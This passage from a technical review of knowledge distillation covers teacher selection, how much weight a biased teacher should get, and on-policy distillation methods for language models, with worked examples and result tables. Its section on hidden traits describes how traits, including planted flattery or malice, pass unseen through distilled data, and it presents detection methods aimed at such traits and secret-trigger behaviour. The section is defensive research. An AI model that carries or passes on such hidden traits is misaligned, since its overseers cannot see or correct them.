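A teacher that is 95% accurate on its original data should then be 82.5% accurate on the new scans. In practice, developers would use many models and first check that the agreement rates lie on a line.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* does not claim that the pattern is universal, and later work found exceptions. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) lists two datasets where the accuracies do not lie on a line. One of them, Camelyon-WILDS, consists of tissue slides from different hospitals, so the method may fail in situations like the second hospital's. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also concludes that neither line holds under every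 shift.

Agreement among teachers is weaker evidence of reliability when they share training data, and adding more of that data can weaken it further. Li and colleagues point out that models that differ only in what the training data left undecided become more alike as the data grow. The models then disagree less, even though inputs from outside the training distribution are as unfamiliar as before. Agreement can also come from the text itself, as when a student's repetition makes the teacher predict another repetition.

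When a teacher and student disagree, either one may be wrong. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) assumes that the teacher is accurate on both home and target data. To correct the student, it generates images on which the teacher is confident and the student is not. If the teacher relied on a shortcut, the same procedure would generate images that teach the student that shortcut. The power-law warning sign for teacher hacking has a similar weakness, because it measures only how the student approaches the teacher.

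### Scores that predict a good teacher

Developers often want to choose among several possible teachers before a full training run, and the most accurate one is not always the best choice. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains that a student copies the teacher's whole probability distribution, so the quality and calibration of that distribution matter as well as the teacher's accuracy.

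Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, propose a score called GRACE that predicts how well a particular student will learn from a particular teacher. It uses the student's gradients, which are the changes to its weights that each of the teacher's answers would call for:

1. The teacher answers 512 prompts four times each, about a sixtieth of the full training set.
2. The developer computes the student's gradient for each answer, adjusts it for length and compresses it to 512 numbers.
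3. The developer divides the prompts into ten parts. For each part, the other nine show which directions are common among the gradients.
4. The score is the average squared size of the gradients in each part, with each direction divided by how common it is in the other nine.

A lower score is better. If 90% of the variation in the other parts lies in one direction and 10% in another, a gradient of size 3 in the common direction adds 3² / 0.9 = 10 to the score. A gradient of only size 1 in the rare direction adds the same amount (1² / 0.1 = 10). The score therefore penalises answers that require large changes, especially changes that few other answers support.

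The researchers trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on school mathematics problems written out by 15 teachers, each at several temperatures. The table compares four ways of choosing a teacher. The last column shows how far the chosen teacher's student fell short of the best student.

| Basis for choosing | Rank correlation with student's accuracy | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
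| Teacher's own accuracy | 0.11 | 7.7 |
| Student's loss on the teacher's answers before training | 0.44 | 5.4 |
| Variety of the gradients | 0.44 | 14.5 |
| GRACE | 0.86 | 0.3 |

The most accurate teacher, a 70-billion-parameter model, produced a student that scored only 44.5%. On a harder set of problems, with a 3-billion-parameter student, choosing the teacher by GRACE left a shortfall of 3.9 points, compared with 5.9 for choosing the most accurate teacher.

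GRACE also predicted which students would do well on reworded versions of the school problems. On altered versions of the harder problems, gradient size alone predicted this better when the changes were simple, but GRACE did as well or better when they were difficult. These tests changed the questions but not the rules of mathematics, so they do not show how the score performs under concept shift.

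The score doesn't measure whether answers are right. This did little harm in these experiments, where removing the teachers' wrong answers hardly changed the results. But a teacher that made the same simple mistake throughout an unfamiliar subject could score well, because its answers would be consistent and easy to learn. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that a teacher that repeats itself before answering can also get a good GRACE score, because the gradients are small, even if the student learns nothing useful.

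### Searching for hidden traits

None of these signals is designed to detect a trait like the love of owls that passed through lists of numbers. A developer who suspected that trait could ask the student about animals, but there are too many possible traits to test for them all. Two methods published in late 2026 look for traits that nobody has named in advance.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for the instruction that best explains a teacher's data. If a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, in theory no other prompt makes the data more probable under the original model. SALVE first learns a prompt made of vectors rather than words. It then has the model describe this prompt in words, and builds the description sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best predict the data.

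In tests on lists of numbers from teachers that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE recovered a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also puts learned vectors into words succeeded in 17, while seven other ways of searching for a prompt never did. SALVE also found the trait in data that had barely affected the student, so passing a behavioural test doesn't show that a student's training data are clean.

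The method also worked on less artificial data. The researchers selected pairs of answers from a real preference dataset to encourage flattery or malice, and at least one run of SALVE described the trait for almost every student model. SALVE almost always returned generic prompts for randomly selected pairs. However, the researchers had built every dataset with a trait to contain it, and some descriptions included invented details, such as a prompt about flattery that also discussed carbohydrates. A single prompt may also capture only the most prominent trait.

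*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for the trait in the student's weights instead. Its method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher, such as numbers, code and news summaries. A trait of the teacher should change the weights similarly each time, while the skills learned will vary. STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as proportional to S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S is the covariance of the changes across datasets.

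Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 5 and 8 in the direction of a skill. The average change is five times as large for the skill. But dividing each average by the variance of the three changes gives 50 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with animal preferences and ten kinds of task. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a student trained on the tenth. At a suitable removal strength, the student lost the preference and still performed its task. Much larger changes along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer can identify a trait without knowing what to ask about.

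STIFLE returns a direction even when no trait exists, so someone has to check what the direction does. It also assumes that the trait appears consistently across datasets and that the tasks don't require it. The experiments covered one model and one type of trait, and did not establish whether the method would find behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, such as a response to a secret trigger.

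## How much weight should a doubtful teacher get?

A developer who suspects that a teacher is unreliable can still give it some weight. If that weight is right, combining the teacher's answers with a small amount of target data can work better than using either alone.

### The basic rule

Suppose the second hospital wants to know the average diameter of its patients' tumours. Its radiologists measure a small sample, whose mean m is right on average but has variance v. The engineers also run the teacher on thousands of unlabelled scans. The teacher's average, t, has almost no random error, but it differs from the truth by a fixed bias b. They combine the two:

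estimate = w · t + (1 − w) · m

The best weight w follows in three steps.

1. If the true average is μ, the error of the estimate is w · b + (1 − w)(m − μ).
2. Since m − μ averages zero and has variance v, the expected squared error is w²b² + (1 − w)²v.
3. The derivative with respect to w is 2wb² − 2(1 − w)v, which is zero when

w = v / (v + b²)

At this weight the expected squared error is vb² / (v + b²), which is smaller than both v and b².

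If tumour diameters have a standard deviation of 1 cm and the radiologists measure 25 tumours, v is 1/25, or 0.04. The table shows what happens when the engineers judge the bias correctly and when they don't.

| True bias (cm) | Weight on teacher | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 (best) | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.104 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 (best) | 0.032 |
| Any | 0 | 0.040 |

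Engineers who expect a bias of 0.1 cm and get one of 0.4 cm end up with 2.6 times the error they would have had by ignoring the teacher. If they expect 0.4 cm and get 0.1 cm, they lose most of the possible gain but still do better than with the sample alone. In general, a weight of w reduces the error only if b² is less than v(2 − w) / w. A weight of 0.8 is safe for biases up to 0.24 cm and a weight of 0.2 for biases up to 0.6 cm, so it is safer to err towards a low weight.

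The right weight also depends on how much target data there is. With a bias of 0.1, the right weight falls from 0.8 for 25 measured tumours to 0.5 for 100 and 0.2 for 400. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' experiment with product pictures, the same source data helped when target labels were scarce but did harm when they were plentiful.

The rule also applies to the teacher's weight α in the standard distillation loss. Suppose 90% of inputs of a certain kind belong to class A and the developer has labels for ten of them. The share of A among those labels has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.009. If the teacher gives A a probability of 0.8, its squared error is 0.01 and the best α is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.01), or 0.47. If it gives A a probability of 0.2, its squared error is 0.49 and the best α is 0.02. Lukasik and colleagues' class weights follow the same logic by reducing α for classes the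 teacher has learned badly.

### Estimating the bias

The expected square of the difference between t and m is b² + v, so (t − m)² − v estimates b². Engineers would replace a negative result with zero. An estimate from a single comparison is very noisy. With a true bias of 0.1, a difference of 0.3 is only one standard error more than expected, but the engineers would then choose a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.8. They can reduce the noise by averaging the estimate over several machines or departments, if they assume the bias is about equally large in each.

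A better way is to run the teacher on the same 25 scans that the radiologists measured, so that the natural variation between tumours cancels out. If the teacher's errors on individual scans have a standard deviation of 0.3 cm, their average over 25 scans has a standard error of 0.06 cm, compared with 0.2 cm for the sample mean. The engineers can subtract this average error from t. The corrected estimate has an expected squared error of about 0.0036, whatever the bias is, which is lower than that of the best weighted average in the table. The correction helps as long as the teacher's errors vary less than the tumours do.

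Neither method works without labels from the target. As the pneumonia example showed, the same scans and teacher answers can fit very different error rates, so the developer has to assume some limit on the bias.

### How statisticians borrow from earlier data

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine a new trial with older ones. A power prior counts each old observation as a fraction a of a new one by raising the likelihood of the old data to the power a. If there are n₀ old observations and n new ones with the same variance, the old mean gets a weight of an₀ / (an₀ + n). With 400 old patients and 25 new ones, full borrowing (a = 1) gives the old mean a weight of 0.94. The weight falls to 0.8 when a is 1/4 and to 0.2 when a is 1/64.

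A robust prior borrows less from the old estimate when the new data conflict with it. For example, a statistician might assume that the true value is equally likely to come from a narrow distribution with standard deviation 0.1 or a wide one with standard deviation 1, both centred on the old estimate. If v is 0.04, the narrow distribution alone would give the old estimate a weight of 0.8, and the wide one a weight of 0.04. The new data determine how much each distribution counts. The combined weight is 0.65 when the new mean is 0.1 from the old estimate, 0.42 when it is 0.4 away, and 0.04 when it is 1 away. The prior protects well against large conflicts but responds less to moderate ones, because a small sample provides little evidence of them.

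Another approach, for regression, is a method by Kuzborskij and Orabona described in Zhang and colleagues' survey of negative transfer. It subtracts the source model's predictions from the target labels, fits a second model to the remainder, and adds the two models' predictions together. A penalty λ keeps the second model small. If the second model is just a constant correction, the source model's weight is λ / (1 + λ), and the best λ is v / b². In the tumour example, the best λ is 4 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.25 for a bias of 0.4. The survey also reports that Yoon and Li found that negative transfer arises when a similar penalty is too strong, and that they proposed a rule for choosing the penalty.

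A more cautious method, SAFEW, starts from a baseline model trained only on target labels and maximises the worst-case improvement over it. It assumes that the truth is some weighted average of the source models' predictions. Suppose the baseline predicts 0.5 and two source models predict 0.7 and 0.9. SAFEW then predicts 0.7, which has a lower squared error than the baseline wherever the truth lies between 0.7 and 0.9. If both source models are too high and the truth is 0.5, SAFEW's prediction is worse than the baseline's.

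### Stopping after a prefix

A language model's teacher makes predictions at thousands of positions, and nobody can estimate a separate bias for each. Most methods for language models therefore set the weight to either 0 or 1. By the rule above, using the teacher alone is better than ignoring it when b² is less than v. Many of these methods use a verifier, a program that checks whether a final answer is correct, to guess when this holds.

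*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (October 2026) uses a verifier to decide how much of a student's answer the teacher should supervise. The teacher has seen a worked solution, but it gets worse at continuing wrong answers as the prefix grows. The method therefore supervises all of a correct answer but only the first 100 tokens of a wrong one.

The researchers chose this cutoff by averaging the teacher's entropy over all tokens up to each position. The averages for correct and wrong answers were almost the same at first, but after about 100 tokens the average for wrong answers stayed higher. Accuracy was best with this cutoff and changed little with nearby ones. Cutting off correct answers too made the students worse, because it discarded useful advice.

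The method also uses forward KL as the loss on correct answers and reverse KL on wrong ones. If r is the teacher's probability for a token divided by the student's, forward KL gives the token an advantage of r − 1 and reverse KL gives it log r. For r = 4 these are 3 and 1.4, and for r = 0.01 they are −0.99 and −4.6. The method makes this choice because forward KL gives larger rewards to tokens the student underuses and reverse KL gives larger penalties to tokens it overuses.

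| Average on three mathematics competitions (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1 | 61.1 | 61.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| Ordinary self-distillation | 42.3 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| With cutoff and two losses | 44.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

Training on mathematics made the models worse at programming. Qwen3-4B's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, fell from 60.3 to 49.2 after ordinary self-distillation and to 54.1 with the new method. The cutoff therefore reduced the damage outside the training subject but did not prevent it. Cui and colleagues' masking, which dropped answers that reached the length limit, also removed supervision that was likely to be bad, but it did not require checking whether an answer was right.

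### Preparing the teacher for student text

A developer can try to reduce the teacher's bias instead of its weight. Zhang and colleagues proposed Student-Prefix Teacher Adaptation (SPTA) for this purpose in *Meet Students Where They Are* (November 2026).

1. The student answers each training problem, and the developer cuts one answer off at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length.
2. The teacher continues from there, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the final answer is correct.
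3. The developer freezes the teacher and uses it for ordinary on-policy distillation.

The reward does not depend on agreement with the student, so the teacher can learn to abandon a mistaken line of reasoning.

When Qwen3-4B took over after the student had written 90% of a solution, it was only 9.9 points more accurate than the student. SPTA raised this lead to 35.2 points. The next table shows the students' gains.

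| Student's average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B as teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as teacher | JustRL-1.5B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 12.5 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 31.5 | 30.2 | 42.0 |
| Teacher first trained on whole problems | 32.0 | 32.4 | |
| SPTA | 35.3 | 33.2 | 42.8 |

Ordinary distillation from the DeepSeek teacher achieved almost nothing. Training the teacher on whole problems produced most of SPTA's improvement with DeepSeek but very little with Qwen3-4B. The experiments did not repeat training runs, so the 0.8-point gain with JustRL-1.5B may be chance. A second round of SPTA with Qwen3-4B raised the student to 36.6%, but it also gave both models more training. All the tests were in mathematics, and a teacher adapted to one student may not suit another.

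### Checking guidance against rewards

In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (August 2026), Gan, Li and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and filter the student's answers. For each answer they compute G, the advantage log π_T − log π_S averaged over the answer's tokens. They keep a correct answer only if G is at least zero and a wrong answer only if G is at most zero. The student then trains on the remaining answers as usual. The method needs no extra answers from either model, and in one comparison it raised training time only from 4.38 to 4.48 hours.

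| Student | Subject | Ordinary distillation | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 44.3% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mathematics | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Programming | 55.0% | 59.0% |

The filter dropped an average of 49% of the Qwen3-8B student's answers and 68% of the DeepSeek student's. The teachers did not necessarily misjudge that many. The average advantage can never be positive, so G was negative for about 94% of the Qwen3-8B student's answers, including many correct ones. The filter therefore dropped correct answers amounting to at least 43% of all that student's answers, and at least 88% of the answers it kept were wrong. As a result, the student learned mainly from text that both the verifier and the teacher marked down.

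A student trained only on the dropped answers still reached 43.4%, up from 26.3% before training and nearly as high as with ordinary distillation. Removing only the correct answers with negative G gave 45.3%, and removing only the wrong answers with positive G gave 45.8%. The filter helps, but a negative G is weak evidence that a teacher is misleading its student, since we would expect it even from a good teacher.

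### Testing the teacher on each prompt

The verifier can also check the teacher's own answers. *Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026) introduces Teacher-Gated On-Policy Distillation (TGOPD), in which the teacher attempts each training problem three times. If at least two attempts succeed, the student learns from the teacher on that problem. Otherwise, the student is trained by reinforcement learning, based on whether its own answers are right.

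If the teacher solves a problem with probability R, it passes this test with probability 3R² − 2R³. That is 97% when R is 0.9, 50% when R is 0.5 and 3% when R is 0.1. So three attempts are enough to identify most problems on which the teacher is very good or very bad.

The teacher's confidence would have been a poor substitute for this test. The researchers collected ten answers from the teacher to each of 2,400 problems per subject and checked whether its confidence could distinguish the problems it solved at least 70% of the time from the rest. The AUC was 0.51 in programming, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, and 0.73 in mathematics. On programming problems that the teacher solved less than half the time, its most confident answer was wrong in 84% of cases.

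The team trained separate students for mathematics, programming and following instructions. TGOPD raised the average score on seven tests from 54.6 to 56.7 for 4-billion-parameter models and from 62.4 to 63.5 for 35-billion-parameter models. TrOPD, an earlier method that relies on agreement between teacher and student, reached 56.5 and 62.7, so TGOPD's advantage over it was small.

On LiveCodeBench, however, the larger student's score rose only from 60.0 to 60.2 with ordinary distillation and fell to 57.8 with TrOPD. With TGOPD it reached 64.0, above the teacher's 62.7. The student had trained on finding the inputs or outputs of programs, but this test required it to write programs, so the task itself had changed.

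A stricter test of the teacher did not always give better results. With five attempts, requiring three successes worked best. Requiring all five lowered the score on one competition to 52.0, below the 54.3 of ordinary distillation, because it rejected too much good advice. Skipping the problems on which the teacher failed also helped. In mathematics, it raised the smaller student's average from 62.2 to 63.5, and adding reinforcement learning on those problems raised it to 64.7. When one student learned all three subjects, skipping worked slightly better than reinforcement learning for the smaller model and slightly worse for the larger one.

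A teacher that passes the test can solve a problem from the beginning, but it may still be unable to continue a student's mistaken solution to the same problem. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B lost most of its advantage when continuing such solutions.

### Replaying the teacher's own steps

When a model works as an agent, for instance by running code or searching for documents, its prefix also contains the results of its earlier actions. In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) record the teacher's own attempts so that it scores steps that follow familiar prefixes. Their method, ReOPD, gives the student the beginning of a recorded attempt. The student writes the next step, and the teacher scores it. The student never carries out the step, so training requires no tools.

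The drawback is that the student does not practise on the situations its own mistakes would create. Liao and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound. At each step, the difference between the ideal training loss and the actual one is at most

2B · TV(student's prefixes, training prefixes) + teacher's average error on the training prefixes

B is an upper limit on the loss. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Text written by the student makes the distance zero but may increase the teacher's error, while text written by the teacher may reduce that error but increases the distance.

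The distance grows with each step of the recorded attempt, because the student becomes less likely to have taken all the same steps. ReOPD therefore trains on early steps more often, choosing step t with probability proportional to 0.6ᵗ. In an attempt with five steps, the first gets 43% of the training and the last gets 6%.

| Task | Teacher | Student | Ordinary on-policy distillation | ReOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
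| Mathematics with Python | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| Mathematics with Python | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| Mathematics with Python | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Mathematics with Python | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-8B | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| Searching Wikipedia | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 40.6% | 40.5% |
| Searching Wikipedia | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.0% |

According to Liao and colleagues, teachers become unreliable on students' text in mathematics but stay reliable in search, so there is less to gain from replay in search. They also expected replay to help more when the gap between teacher and student was larger, but the results don't consistently show this. The Qwen3-4B student gained less with the 30B teacher than with the 8B one. Stronger support for their explanation comes from an experiment that kept the Qwen3-8B teacher but took the recorded attempts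 from other models. Attempts by larger or stronger models produced worse students than the teacher's own attempts did. A teacher thus seems most useful on text like its own, even when another model's text contains fewer mistakes.

### Several teachers at once

Averaging several teachers reduces only the errors they don't share. If each teacher's error consists of a common part c and an independent part with variance s², the average of K teachers has an expected squared error of c² + s²/K. With c = 0.2 and s² = 0.09, averaging nine teachers instead of using one reduces it from 0.13 to 0.05, but adding more teachers can't bring it below 0.04. The same limit applies to RAVEN.

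When teachers have different specialities, sending each prompt to the right one requires labelled prompts. *MOPD-Router* (2026) avoids this by weighting three teachers separately at every token. The teachers specialise in mathematics, code and following instructions, and all come from the same base model.

The most successful weighting, ExpertAlign, compares two changes in log probability over the student's 16 most likely tokens. One is the change from the base model to the teacher, which reflects what the teacher learned in its special training. The other is the change the teacher would make to the student. If their dot product is positive, the teacher's correction reflects its speciality and counts. Suppose the base model gives two tokens equal probability and the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The teacher's correction counts if the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4, but not if the student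 gives them 0.9 and 0.1, because it would then pull the student back towards the base model.

A student with 4 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of unlabelled prompts, averaged 47.9 on nine tests when all teachers had equal weight. Giving confident teachers more weight raised the average only to 48.1, so confidence was again almost useless for deciding which teacher to trust. ExpertAlign raised it to 53.8, but it does not check whether a teacher is right, and it requires access to the base model.

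Sending each prompt to the right specialist does not guarantee a good result either. Song and Zheng note that good specialists do not automatically produce a student with all their strengths. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, studied a student with two teachers, one that called software tools and one that answered users directly. The student called tools on 14.2% of the prompts that needed a direct answer, compared with 4.9% for a model fine-tuned on both kinds of example.

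The cause was that the system sent the student only the probabilities of each teacher's 32 most likely tokens, to save bandwidth. On prompts that needed a direct answer, the teacher's 32 tokens held 99.99% of the probability but included the token that starts a tool call only 0.4% of the time. The loss ignored tokens outside the list, so when that token was missing, the student wasn't corrected for giving it too much probability. On prompts that needed a tool, the other teacher always ranked that token first, so training encouraged tool calls but could rarely discourage them.

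Shen and colleagues confirmed this by adding the missing token to the list in different ways.

| Training | Unnecessary tool calls | Necessary tool calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's top 32 tokens | 14.2% | 91.5% |
| Tool token added at the first position | 13.5% | 91.5% |
| Tool token added at every position | 3.7% | 79.1% |
| Student's top 32 tokens added | 7.4% | 87.0% |

Correcting only the first position made the student start with ordinary text and call the tool later. Correcting every position solved that problem but suppressed many calls the student should have made. Adding an unrelated token with a similarly low probability hardly changed anything, which rules out the longer list as the explanation. Including the student's own most likely tokens was a reasonable compromise, though it made training steps 16% slower. It did better than the original system when unnecessary calls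 were weighted at least as heavily as missed ones, and worse when missed calls were weighted at least twice as heavily.

A specialist teacher can also do harm outside its field, because its training changed how it behaves there. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) reports that students inherit these changes and forget earlier skills when they learn several tasks in sequence. Its alternative is to create each teacher by adding a learned prompt to the student's base model, without changing that model's weights.

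### What each method requires

All the methods for language models in the table need the teacher's token probabilities, so a developer who can get only text from a competitor's model can't use them.

| Method | Verifier | Other requirements | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix cutoff | Yes | Worked solutions | Mathematics, programming, questions about images |
| SPTA | Yes | Access to the teacher's weights | Mathematics |
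| Filtering by reward | Yes | None | Mathematics, programming |
| TGOPD | Yes | Three extra answers per prompt | Mathematics, programming, instructions |
| ReOPD | No | Recorded attempts by the teacher | Mathematics, search |
| ExpertAlign | No | Several specialists and their base model | Mathematics, programming, instructions |

The statistical methods need labels from the target instead, and RAVEN needs several teachers but no labels.

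Few of these experiments involved much distribution shift beyond that caused by the student's own text. Gan and colleagues trained their Qwen teachers and students on the same problems, and so did Liao and colleagues, so the teachers were familiar with the questions. ReOPD's search tests included five sets of questions from outside the training data. With the Qwen3-4B teacher, ReOPD nearly matched ordinary distillation on four sets but scored 37.6% on the fifth, compared with 44.0% for ordinary distillation, a difference of eight questions out of 125.

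The prefix cutoff has some of the best evidence under distribution shift. A small vision-language model trained with it on financial charts and questions improved by 0.7 to 2.6 points on three unfamiliar sets of image questions, while another self-distillation method made the model slightly worse on all three.

None of these tests resembles the second hospital's problem, where the inputs are unfamiliar to the teacher and no program can check the answers. A radiologist would have to check them. With even 25 scans labelled this way, the engineers could start to estimate the teacher's bias, but four of the six methods in the table would need a verified answer for every training scan.
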